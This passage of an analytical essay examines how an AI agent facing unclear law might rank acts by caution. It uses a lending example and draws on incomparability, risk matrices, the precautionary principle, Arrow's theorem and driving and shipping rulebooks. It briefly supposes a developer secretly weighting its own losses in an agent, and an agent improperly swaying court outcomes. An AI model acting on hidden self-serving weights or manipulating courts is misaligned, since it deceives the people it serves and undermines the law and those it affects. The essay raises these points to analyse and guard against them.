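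Equal entries also make dominance more likely, because an entry that is the same for both acts can't stop one from dominating the other. The formula assumes there are none, but they are common in law because many acts bring no risk of prison for anybody or no loss for the developer.

Correlation can also make dominance less likely than the formula suggests. When a rule protects one party at another's expense, as with the developer and the borrower in the lending example, an act that is better for one will often be worse for the other, so the correlation is negative. An agent is therefore more likely to find a safest act when all the losses fall on one party than when they fall on parties with opposed interests.

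### Whether the gap is really a tie

Someone might object that two "incomparable" acts are just tied. If they are equally safe, the agent can pick either at random, and the slightest advantage should decide between them.

A small change to the example tests whether the two acts are equally safe. Suppose the regulator takes 2.5% off the fine for lenders that keep good records. The lender's fine for using the woman's age falls to $195,000, its expected loss falls from $4,000 to $3,900, and the profile becomes (3.9, 2, 0), which is better than (4, 2, 0). If the original acts were equally safe, the new profile would also be better than (4, 0, 2.4), since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. But it doesn't dominate (4, 0, 2.4), because the developer still does worse under it. The two remain unranked despite the $100 saving, so the original acts weren't equally safe.

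Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it back to the 1950s. Its best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two can't have been equally good. Ruth Chang, who gave the argument its name, states it in general terms:

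1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

Under the dominance test, the first three statements are facts about the numbers, so anyone who disputes them must dispute the profiles. A critic can still say that dominance is too crude a test and that one act is safer overall in some way it misses. On that view, the third statement becomes a judgement that a $100 saving for the lender doesn't make using the woman's age safer overall. That seems hard to deny. The choice is difficult because of how the developer's risk compares with the borrower's, and the $100 has no bearing on that comparison.

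Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague. A man with a few hairs may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs more carefully won't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that one act is safer overall. If so, the third statement is not true and the argument fails. Gustafsson (2013) rejects the small-improvement argument on the ground that some of its comparisons may be indeterminate in this way. John Broome goes further, arguing that if "better" is vague, no two things are incomparable, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have offered counterexamples.

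The lending example gives the vagueness reply some support. Almost everyone would call ignoring the borrower's age the safer act if her expected loss were one cent, and using it the safer act if her expected loss were $30,000. Nobody could name the exact amount at which the answer changes, which is typical of vague words. But a defender of incomparability can accept all of this and say that, for amounts in the middle, neither act is safer.

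Another reply is that a complete ranking exists but nobody knows it. This is often true in law to some extent, because a court may later say which of two breaches is more serious. In the example, though, the agent already knows every probability and amount. The missing fact would have to be how much a dollar lost by the developer counts against a dollar lost by the borrower, and reading the lending statute more closely would not reveal that.

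Chang thinks instead that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity, although neither was more creative than the other and they weren't equally creative. On this view, the small-improvement argument shows that the acts aren't equally safe, but it doesn't show that they can't be compared.

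Chang and others also insist that things can only be compared in some respect. In the lending example, we can say which reading is safer for the lender and which is safer for the borrower. But if we don't specify for whom, there may be no answer to which reading is safer until somebody says how to combine the parties' losses.

The agent's next step depends on which view is closest to the truth, though it doesn't have to settle the debate. If the gap comes from ignorance, more legal research is worth paying for. If it comes from vagueness, research won't help, and somebody has to draw a line, as legislatures do when they set the age of adulthood. If the acts are on a par or incomparable, somebody has to decide how much each party's losses count. On any of these views, the agent shouldn't let a $100 saving for the lender decide between the two acts, although it could if they were tied.

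## Ranking readings by a single number

The lender's agent has to answer the woman's application even though neither act dominates the other. It could pick one measure of caution and take the act with the lower figure. A single number ranks every pair of acts, so the agent could always choose.

The lending example contains the figures for four such measures. Using the woman's age is unlawful if Reading 1 or Reading 3 is correct, and ignoring it is unlawful if Reading 2 is correct. The chance of an official sanction is 60% × 5% for using her age and 40% × 50% for ignoring it.

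| Measure | Use her age | Ignore her age | Act it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the act is unlawful | 60% | 40% | Ignore |
| Chance of an official sanction | 3% | 20% | Use |
| Largest single loss | $200,000 | $30,000 | Ignore |
| Expected total loss | $6,000 | $6,400 | Use |

All four use the same facts, and people who call themselves cautious could defend any of them.

### The case for each measure

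The chance that an act is unlawful is a suitable measure for an agent that is supposed to obey the law for its own sake. It doesn't depend on whether anyone notices the breach, and the agent doesn't have to estimate a fine. But it treats all breaches as equally serious, whether a late form or a ruinous loan. It also depends on whose breaches the agent counts. The 60% includes a 20% chance that the developer is the liable party. If the agent counts only breaches by the lender, its principal, the figure is 40% for both acts.

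Ranking readings by the chance of an official sanction makes sense for a company that would lose something valuable after any sanction, however small. A lender might need a clean record to renew its licence, and a $500 fine would spoil that record as much as a $200,000 one. The agent can also count regulators' past cases, whereas it has to judge for itself how plausible each reading is. The measure has the same problems as any other based on enforcement. It also leaves out harm to the borrower, because a loan she can't repay is not a sanction.

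Ranking readings by their largest single loss requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when the probabilities are guesses. It suits a small lender that a $200,000 fine would put out of business. However, the ranking would be the same if the chance of that fine were one in a million. It also treats losing a dollar as equally harmful to everyone. If the companies are worth $50 million each and the woman has savings of $60,000, the fine takes 0.4% of a company's wealth and the bad loan takes half of hers. Measured as a share of wealth, the largest loss falls on her, and the cautious act is to use her age.

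The expected total uses the most information, since it covers every party, amount and probability. People usually defend it by arguing that over many cases, the average loss per case approaches the expected loss. An agent that handled 1,000 applications like this one would cause an expected loss of $6.0 million by using age and $6.4 million by ignoring it.

That defence is weaker for unsettled law than for car accidents, because the same reading is correct for all 1,000 applications. If the agent uses age every time, the total loss is about $10 million if Reading 1 or Reading 3 is correct, and nothing if Reading 2 is. If it ignores age every time, the total loss is either about $16 million or nothing. Losses average out only for an agent that faces many unrelated legal questions.

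### The weight hidden in the total

An expected total gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. To see how much depends on this, let *v* be the weight on a dollar lost by the developer and *b* the weight on a dollar lost by the borrower, and keep the lender's weight at 1. In thousands of dollars, the totals are:

use her age: 4 + 2*v*

ignore her age: 4 + 2.4*b*

The lender's expected loss is $4,000 either way, so it cancels. Using her age has the lower total when 2*v* is less than 2.4*b*, that is, when *v*/*b* is less than 1.2. If a dollar lost by the developer counts for more than 1.2 times a dollar lost by the borrower, ignoring her age is the safer act.

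The lending statute doesn't mention any ratio, and reasonable people could choose one above or below 1.2. The borrower is probably much poorer than the developer, so a dollar means more to her, which is a reason to set the ratio well below 1. But somebody might give the developer's losses extra weight because the same model could repeat the mistake at other lenders. A developer could also build a high weight on its own losses into the agent without telling anybody.

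The result is just as sensitive to the estimates. If the chance that the woman loses her $30,000 were 16% instead of 20%, her expected loss would fall from $2,400 to $1,920. The total for ignoring her age would then fall from $6,400 to $5,920, slightly less than the $6,000 for using it. Nobody can estimate the chance of a loan going wrong accurately enough to make a $400 difference meaningful, but the agent would still report that one act was safer.

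### Predicting what a court would decide

The chance that an act is unlawful has the strongest institutional support of the four, because it resembles a proposal O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, in which an agent facing unclear law could act "in accordance with its prediction of how a court would likely decide". This has the advantage of tying the agent's legal decisions to people who already have authority to interpret the law. Courts settle disputes when the law is controversial, and conscientious people generally give weight to courts' interpretations even when no judgment binds them.

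To apply the proposal, an agent that wants to avoid breaking the law should predict whether a court would hold the act unlawful, not which reading the court would adopt. Suppose the chances of a court adopting Readings 1, 2 and 3 were 35%, 40% and 25%. Reading 2, which requires the agent to use the woman's age, would be the most likely. But a court would be 60% likely to hold that using her age was unlawful, because Readings 1 and 3 both forbid it.

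With the original chances, the agent would ignore the woman's age. This chooses by likelihood instead of caution. An agent that followed its prediction would also go ahead with an act that had a 45% chance of being a serious crime, even if doing nothing was lawful and would lose its principal only a little time. Most people wouldn't call that the most restrictive course.

The agent could instead act only when it was at least 90% confident that a court would approve. For the lender's agent, neither using the woman's age nor ignoring it would meet that threshold. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and it would be odd to choose the same one for a parking rule and for a law against poisoning a river.

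The two limits from the discussion of enforcement also apply here. Predictions help little with questions that no court is likely to hear, and the agent must not factor in its own ability to sway the outcome improperly. In the lending case, the agent should predict what an honest court would decide if it knew all the facts, including how the scoring system treated age.

O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that if a single trial judge could change the interpretation that every law-following agent acts on, people would put more pressure on judges, and one judge's unusual philosophy or honest mistake would spread much further than it does now. They suggest that disputes about the law governing such agents should go first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress has used three-judge panels in certain election cases for a similar reason.

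The proposal doesn't depend on Holmes's view that a legal duty is just a prediction about courts. Legal philosophers have heavily criticised that view, but people can still reasonably rely on predictions when they have to act before the law is clear. A lawyer who thinks a court is likely to get the answer wrong may still advise a client to plan for that ruling.

### How companies score legal risk

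Companies that have to rank hundreds of legal risks seldom rely only on predicting how a court would rule. Many use a scoring grid, also called a risk matrix. *Risk management. Guidelines for the management of legal risk* (ISO 31022, 2020) is the international standard for the field and supplements the general risk standard, ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that any organisation, in any industry, can adapt the guidelines. The annexes give optional examples of how to estimate the likelihood and consequences of legal events.

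A typical grid scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. The best argument for the grid is that staff with no training in statistics can fill it in, managers can quickly see which risks to discuss, and the company keeps a record of why it worried about one matter more than another.

The first problem is multiplying the scores. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that these scores are ordinal, meaning that they show only the order of the categories. A severity of 4 needn't be twice as bad as a severity of 2. Multiplying the words "high" and "moderate" would make no sense, and replacing them with numbers only makes the calculation look valid.

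The lender's two risks illustrate this. Using the woman's age brings a 2% chance of paying $200,000, and ignoring it brings a 20% chance of paying $20,000, so the average loss is $4,000 either way. A company might reasonably adopt either of these two grids.

| Score | Chance, grid A | Loss, grid A | Chance, grid B | Loss, grid B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1,000 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
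| 2 | 1–5% | $1,000–10,000 | 1–10% | $10,000–25,000 |
| 3 | 5–15% | $10,000–50,000 | 10–30% | $25,000–100,000 |
| 4 | 15–50% | $50,000–250,000 | 30–60% | $100,000–250,000 |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $250,000 | Over 60% | Over $250,000 |

On grid A, the risk score is 2 × 4 = 8 for using her age and 4 × 3 = 12 for ignoring it, so the agent should use it. On grid B, the risk score is 2 × 4 = 8 for using her age and 3 × 2 = 6 for ignoring it, so the agent should ignore it. The company chose between these answers when it set the band boundaries, probably without thinking about lending law.

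### Cox's proof

A grid can also get a clear case wrong by rating a smaller risk above a larger one, as Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Krisper repeats one of his examples, which uses a grid from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much as the second. Both get the top score for frequency, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the grid rates the larger leak as medium risk and the smaller one as high.

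Cox also showed that a grid can be worse than guessing. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain the argument with a four-cell grid in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). A risk is high if its likelihood and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high.

As a legal example, suppose a company sets its cutoffs at a 50% chance and a $50,000 loss. Suppose also that its larger losses are less likely, with a loss of *x* thousand dollars having a (75 − *x*)% chance. Here are three of its risks.

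| Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5,000 | $3,500 | Medium |
| 35% | $40,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| 5% | $70,000 | $3,500 | Medium |

These three are typical. The expected loss, in thousands of dollars, is *x* × (75 − *x*) / 100, which rises until *x* is 37.5 and then falls. A risk is low on both scales only when *x* is between 25 and 50, where the expected loss is always above $12,500. Every risk that the grid rates as medium has an expected loss below $12,500. The company would therefore get every comparison between a medium risk and a low one backwards, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

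The proof requires likelihood to fall as severity rises, which is often the case in law. Becker's argument implies that a legislature may set a large fine because breaches are hard to catch. The lending example has this pattern, with a 5% chance of a $200,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $20,000 one. A grid may therefore be least reliable for the laws whose penalties legislators set most carefully.

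One response to Cox has been to build better grids. The Eight to Late blog post *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises Cox's conditions for a sensible grid. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, risks of equal size should share a colour as far as possible, and a small change in a risk shouldn't move it from the top category to the bottom. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the published grids it examined had inconsistent colours, with some "unacceptable" cells holding smaller risks than some cells that called only for monitoring.

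Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the flaw matters in practice. Using data from 1987 to 1996, they placed twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood on a grid. More severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. Even so, the grid put the real infections in broadly the right order, and every medium risk was larger than every low one. However, the largest risk in the low category was about a thousand times the smallest. To produce a reversal, they had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

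They concluded that organisations shouldn't abandon grids altogether but should treat them as only one input to a decision. Krisper would replace them with estimates in real units, with ranges to show the uncertainty. For an agent, Krisper's view seems right. A human committee may notice a strange score and ignore it, but when an agent acts on the score, nobody is there to notice the mistake. An agent can also multiply a probability by a sum of money as easily as it can multiply two grid scores.

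Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on risk assessment that lists, among the limits of grids, the difficulty of combining or comparing the level of risk "for different categories of consequences". Real units would not remove this difficulty, which also applies to Krisper's estimates whenever one risk is a fine for a company and the other is harm to a stranger.

### Whether precaution is a coherent rule

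Grids and expected totals let a large enough gain in one place make up for a loss elsewhere. Some people think caution means refusing this trade when the loss is catastrophic. The precautionary principle, which governments have written into environmental treaties, is the best-known version of this idea. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. An agent instructed to take the most restrictive reading applies the same idea to law, since it must avoid a possible breach before anybody has shown that it is one.

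The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that nobody can use the principle to choose between acts without giving up some other reasonable requirement. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four requirements that Peterson found to be inconsistent:

- Precaution: if two acts could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe, and the chance isn't negligible, the agent should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to lead to it.
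- Trade-offs: if ordinary bad results become more likely at the expense of better ones, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the agent doesn't prefer the other.
- Total order: the agent can rank every pair of acts consistently.

The clash is easiest to see between the precaution and trade-off requirements. Suppose a lender regards losing its licence as a catastrophe. One procedure carries a 2% chance of this, and a second carries a 1% chance but brings more customer complaints. The trade-off requirement implies that some number of complaints would make the two procedures equally good. But if the difference between 2% and 1% is large enough for precaution to apply, the lender must still prefer the second procedure, so it can't also find them equally good.

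Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his premises. He argues that people who believe in precaution already see catastrophes as a different kind of loss, which no amount of ordinary benefit can offset. They would never have agreed to the trade-off requirement, so the contradiction doesn't undermine their position. He also has a moral worry that the requirement would let an economic gain in one place offset deaths in another.

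His other objections concern uncertainty and the way Peterson states the precautionary requirement. Peterson assumes that the agent can list the possible results of each act, but the principle matters most when nobody can. For example, people who worried about chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, might not have thought to list damage to the ozone layer. An agent that hasn't thought of Reading 4 in the lending case is in the same position.

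Boyer-Kassem also says that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the likeliest catastrophe under each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant where the repair team must choose between two methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method would kill the team in one situation, which has a 20% chance of occurring. The second would kill them in eight situations, each with a chance of about 5%, or 40% altogether. A team following Peterson's rule would compare 20% with 5% and choose the second method, which is twice as likely to kill them. An agent would make the same mistake if it compared the chance of Reading 2 with the chance of Reading 1 and forgot that Reading 3 forbids the same act.

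Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that each of these objections could be answered, and Boyer-Kassem defended the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since strengthened Peterson's side. He dropped the dominance requirement and the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of acts. He also weakened the trade-off requirement to the claim that, in at least one case, an agent may accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe, and precaution still contradicts that claim.

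A defender of precaution has to concede only a modest claim for the contradiction to appear. This makes the dispute simpler, because a defender can openly deny that claim. But denying it seems to have serious drawbacks. A lender could always reduce its chance of losing its licence a little further by making fewer loans, and by this rule it should keep doing so as long as each step made a noticeable difference. Peterson's original argument allows a weaker use of the precautionary principle, as a way of deciding who has to prove that an act is safe.

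Stewart suggests keeping some of both ideas. The agent works with a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. It first discards any act that doesn't have the best expected result on at least one probability in the range. It then picks the remaining act whose worst expected result is least bad. In the lending example, suppose the agent can say only that Reading 2 has a 30% to 50% chance, and it counts everybody's dollars equally.

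| Chance of Reading 2 | Expected total if it uses her age | Expected total if it ignores her age |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7,000 | $4,800 |
| 40% | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $8,000 |

Each act is best somewhere in the range, so neither is ruled out. The worst total is $7,000 for using her age and $8,000 for ignoring it, so the agent uses her age. If the range were 25% to 45%, the worst total would be $7,500 for using her age and $7,200 for ignoring it, so the agent would ignore it. This method reflects uncertainty about the probabilities better than a single estimate does, but the answer still depends on the ends of the range and on the equal weights.

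### Letting the measures vote

Since no measure is obviously the right one, the agent might choose the act that does best on the most measures. In the lending example, the four measures produce a tie. If the agent drops the expected total, which already mixes several concerns, ignoring the woman's age does best on two of the remaining three measures.

Voting stops working when there is a third possible act. The lender's agent could also leave the application unanswered, which would certainly breach the undisputed thirty-day clause. Suppose the regulator imposes a $5,000 fine for one in ten such breaches, and that no other losses count.

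| Act | Chance that it is unlawful | Chance of a sanction | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use her age | 60% | 3% | $200,000 |
| Ignore her age | 40% | 20% | $30,000 |
| Leave unanswered | 100% | 10% | $5,000 |

Ignoring her age has a lower chance of being unlawful and a smaller maximum loss than using it. Using her age has a lower chance of being unlawful and a lower chance of a sanction than leaving her unanswered. Leaving her unanswered has a lower chance of a sanction and a smaller maximum loss than ignoring her age. Each act is worse than another on two of the three measures, so an agent that prefers whichever act wins on most measures could keep switching between them forever. The French mathematician Condorcet noticed this problem with elections in the eighteenth century.

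In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings of candidates, but the mathematics is the same if measures of caution rank legal acts. Suppose there are at least three acts and at least two measures, and a rule sees only the order in which each measure puts the acts. Arrow showed that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

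- It works whatever order each measure puts the acts in.
- Its overall ranking is a scale, covering every pair of acts consistently.
- If every measure ranks one act safer than another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two acts depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure decides every comparison regardless of the others.

A plausible points system can violate the fourth condition. Each measure gives two points to its safest act, one to the next and none to the last. In the table above, all three acts tie at three points. If the agent removes "leave unanswered" and each measure gives one point to the safer of the other two, ignoring the woman's age beats using it by two points to one. Including an act that no law-abiding lender would choose therefore changes how the other two rank, so anyone who could add acts to the list could manipulate the result.

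Most people would use the numbers themselves and not just their order. But the agent then has to decide how many dollars a percentage point of illegality is worth. Without such a rate, the expected total for leaving the woman unanswered is only $500, far below the other two, so the agent would choose the one act that every reading forbids.

It could fix this by adding a charge for each breach, multiplied by the chance that the act is one.

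| Charge for a breach | Use her age | Ignore her age | Leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $6,400 | $500 |
| $9,000 | $11,400 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $10,400 | $10,500 |

With a charge of $9,000 the agent still leaves her unanswered, and at $10,000 it ignores her age. Using her age had a lower total than ignoring it when there was no charge, but it never has the lowest total of the three options. A law-following agent needs some charge of this kind, but no statute sets a dollar value for an unpunished breach.

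Arrow's conditions are less compelling for measures than for voters. A dictator is objectionable in an election because every citizen deserves a say, but a measure such as the largest single loss has no such right. So the agent may let one measure override the others if there is a good legal reason to put that concern first. It could also accept that some pairs of acts will go unranked. Dominance leaves such gaps but satisfies every other condition on the list. To rank every pair, the agent needs somebody's judgement about which losses matter more, either to set the weights or to choose the overriding measure.

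## Ranking readings by priorities among legal concerns

An agent can let one concern override another without assigning a numerical weight to either. Engineers who build self-driving cars have studied how to do this because traffic rules often conflict and nobody has agreed on an order for all of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer.

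A rulebook is a set of rules, some of which outrank others. Each rule is a score that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, and zero means full compliance. Worse violations should score higher. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit gave 0 below the limit and 1 above it, slowing down would not improve the score of a car that had already exceeded the limit. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit. Likewise, a lender that misses a thirty-day deadline to answer should still answer on day thirty-one, and a score that counts days late gives the lender's agent a reason to do so.

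A rulebook doesn't completely forbid any outcome, so if every available outcome is bad, the car chooses the least bad one. An agent with a rulebook therefore can't get stuck as the lender's agent did under deny-overrides, when every act on its list was vetoed.

Write *r*(*x*) for how badly outcome *x* violates rule *r*. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* when:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

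In words, for each rule on which *x* does worse, some rule on which *x* does better must outrank it. If no rule outranks any other, *x* must not do worse on any rule, and the test is the same as dominance. If the ranking covers every pair of rules, the highest-ranked rule on which *x* does better or worse decides the comparison, just as the first differing letter decides alphabetical order. Most rulebooks rank some pairs of rules but not others.

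### Passing an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and keeping the path short lowest. Lane keeping and clearance (the distance from the obstacle) rank between them, and neither outranks the other.

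Path b is longer than path a, but it is better because it gets past the obstacle, and the rule requiring that outranks length. Paths c and d are better than path a for the same reason, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Paths b and c are incomparable because b passes too close to the obstacle, c leaves the lane, and the rules they break are not ranked against each other. Path b is shorter than c, but that doesn't decide between them because length ranks below both rules.

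A developer who wants a complete ranking has to put one of the two middle rules above the other. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order of the paths from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, path b drops to third and the order is c, d, b, a. In planning tests for the company's research car, the planned path stayed inside the lane under one ranking and crossed the line under the other.

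### Whose fault the collision is

In another example from Censi and colleagues, a collision is certain. The car can either stay in its lane and hit an obstacle, or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle, which would be its fault. They split the rule against collisions into two, one scoring collisions that are the car's fault and the other scoring collisions that somebody else causes, and rank the first above the second. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

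They tested the idea by feeding the planning software false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions in which the car was at fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher speed than when it swerved.

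Both versions look like safety rules because both score only collisions. But the second also accounts for the operator's liability, so the car accepted a harder impact to avoid one that would have been its fault. Under this ranking, the car would accept any collision caused by somebody else, however violent, to avoid an at-fault scrape at walking pace.

There is still a good argument for the second version. The driver in the opposite lane was entitled to be there and had done nothing wrong. Swerving would have made that driver suffer a collision to make someone else's less severe. A rule against causing collisions protects innocent people as well as the operator.

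Whoever writes the rule can tell these two reasons apart by asking whether the ranking would stay the same if someone else had to pay. If a new statute made operators pay for every collision regardless of fault, the other driver would be just as innocent, but the operator would no longer save money by staying in its lane. In the lending case, Readings 1 and 3 forbid the same act and protect the same applicants, and differ only in who is liable. If an agent tried harder to avoid breaches for which the developer was liable than those for which the lender was liable, the extra effort would protect only the developer. Censi and colleagues think public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability.

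### Adding priorities without reversing any

Developers can start with a rulebook that leaves much open and complete it in stages. Censi and colleagues allow three operations:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking.
- Rule aggregation merges two rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

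They prove that none of these operations overturns a strict preference. If *x* was better than *y* before, it still is afterwards.

The reason is easiest to see for priority refinement. If *x* is better than *y*, then for each rule on which *x* does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Ranking another pair of rules doesn't change those rankings, so *x* is still better. With augmentation, *x* must do better than *y* on at least one of the old rules, and that rule outranks the new one, so the new rule can't count against *x*. With aggregation, if *x* does worse on one of the two merged rules, it does better on a higher-ranked rule, which also outranks the merged rule.

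Adding a rule anywhere else is riskier. Path c beats path d only because it is shorter. If the developer added a rule about passenger comfort above the rule about length, and d was smoother, d would beat c.

Wongpiromsarn, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, adds in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) that developers can always complete a rulebook until it ranks every pair of rules, without contradicting its existing preferences. An act that is best under the completed rulebook is also one of the best under the original, so completing a rulebook chooses among acts that the original left open.

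Changing a weight in a total gives no such guarantee. In the lending example, using the woman's age had the lower expected total as long as a dollar lost by the developer counted for less than 1.2 times a dollar lost by the borrower. Raising that ratio from 1.1 to 1.3 would increase the total for using her age from $6,200 to $6,600 and leave the total for ignoring it at $6,400. The agent would reverse a strict preference, and nobody could tell from the new totals alone.

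This comparison is slightly unfair to weights. Choosing a weight for the first time is a form of aggregation, which the theorem covers, and swapping two priorities can reverse a preference just as changing a weight can. The theorem guarantees that earlier preferences survive additions to a ranking, but not revisions of it. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, includes a method for revising a ranking. The method sorts rules into groups, because setting the priority of every pair separately would be too much work. An algorithm then swaps the priorities of whole groups to fit people's judgements about which of several paths is better. Each swap may reverse a preference in the earlier rulebook.

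Grouping rules saves a lot of work. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their software, but estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen groups. Twelve groups form only 66 pairs to compare, instead of the 19,900 formed by 200 separate rules.

### Ships with two duties at once

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea impose two duties without ranking them. A ship must keep its course and speed while another ship overtakes it, and must turn out of the way of a ship crossing from its right. If both situations arise at once, it can't fulfill both duties. The regulations put avoiding immediate danger above strict compliance with either duty, but they are written for two ships at a time and don't settle which duty takes priority. This now matters in practice because a code adopted in 2026 requires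 autonomous ships to comply with the regulations.

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) build on rulebooks in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. They score each ship's breaches of two duties towards every other ship, and they score a collision by the speed at which the two ships meet. Avoiding collisions outranks both duties, and neither duty outranks the other. Shipowners may rank the two duties for their own ship, because the law leaves that open, and may add their own aims, such as a short route, below the legal ones.

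The software then looks for Nash equilibria, which are sets of paths, one for each ship, in which no ship could do better by its own ranking if it changed only its own path. Owners don't have to reveal their priorities. Each ship proposes the sets it would accept, and the ships keep only those that all of them proposed. If several sets remain, they choose the one with the lowest total collision severity. If there is a tie, they choose the one with the smallest total breach of the other duties.

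Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters, based on five layouts. None ended in a collision.

| Encounter | Ships | Breaches of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing, one ship fishing | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle, one ship fishing | 3 | 1 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| Ships of different classes | 4 | 5 |
| Gauntlet | 4 | 2 |

In the triangle, each ship had to give way to one of the other two and hold its course for the third. All three turned right, so each gave way but broke its duty to hold course.

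Lercher and colleagues classify all thirteen breaches as "forced", meaning that the ship could not have reduced the breach by changing its own path without doing worse on a concern that outranked it or had no ranking against it. This result follows from the method, because the software rejects any set of paths in which a ship could change only its own path and do better by its own ranking. The simulations do show that sets of paths without collisions existed in all seven encounters, and they record which duties the ships breached in each.

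A second test checked for ships that ignored the regulations. In each of four simulations, one ship went straight to its destination at full speed while the others complied. The test flagged a ship if another path would have been better by the legal ranking alone, so an inspector wouldn't need to know the owners' private priorities. It flagged three of the four ships that went straight. The fourth had a duty to hold its course relative to both other ships, so its path was lawful. An agent can evidently pursue its principal's interests, and make others adjust, without breaking any rule.

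The triangle example also tested the refinement theorem. Under the legal ranking alone, 102 sets of paths were equilibria. Adding the owners' aims reduced this to 17. When one ship put giving way above holding course, 11 remained, and when another ship then chose the opposite priority, 6 remained. Each group lay inside the one before, so no private priority had made an unlawful set acceptable. Lercher and colleagues contrast this with weighted sums, where changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit.

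Changes in the law can work the same way, as long as they only add priorities. In the triangle with a fishing vessel, ranking the ships' duties by the regulations' vessel classes cut the lawful sets from 92 to 50. In all 42 sets removed, a motor vessel had failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

The evidence is limited because every ship chose its whole path in advance from a fixed list, such as 41 paths each in the triangle, and couldn't adjust as the encounter developed. A path missing from the list might have avoided a breach. The largest encounter had only four ships but 164,934 combinations to check, and the count grows exponentially as ships are added. The final choice among lawful sets also depends on a sum that counts every ship's breaches equally, so the method still uses weights at the last step.

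### Priorities in the lending case

The lender's agent can treat each party's expected loss as a rule. The first row below gives these losses in thousands of dollars, in the order lender, developer, borrower.

| Concern that comes first | Use her age | Ignore her age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 2.4) | Incomparable |
| Borrower's loss | $0 | $2,400 | Use her age |
| Developer's fine | $2,000 | $0 | Ignore her age |
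| Lender's loss | $4,000 | $4,000 | Tie, so the next concern decides |

If the agent puts the borrower first, it follows Reading 2. If it puts the developer first, it follows Reading 1, and the result is like that of the car that put its own fault first, because the company avoids the fine while somebody else bears a loss.

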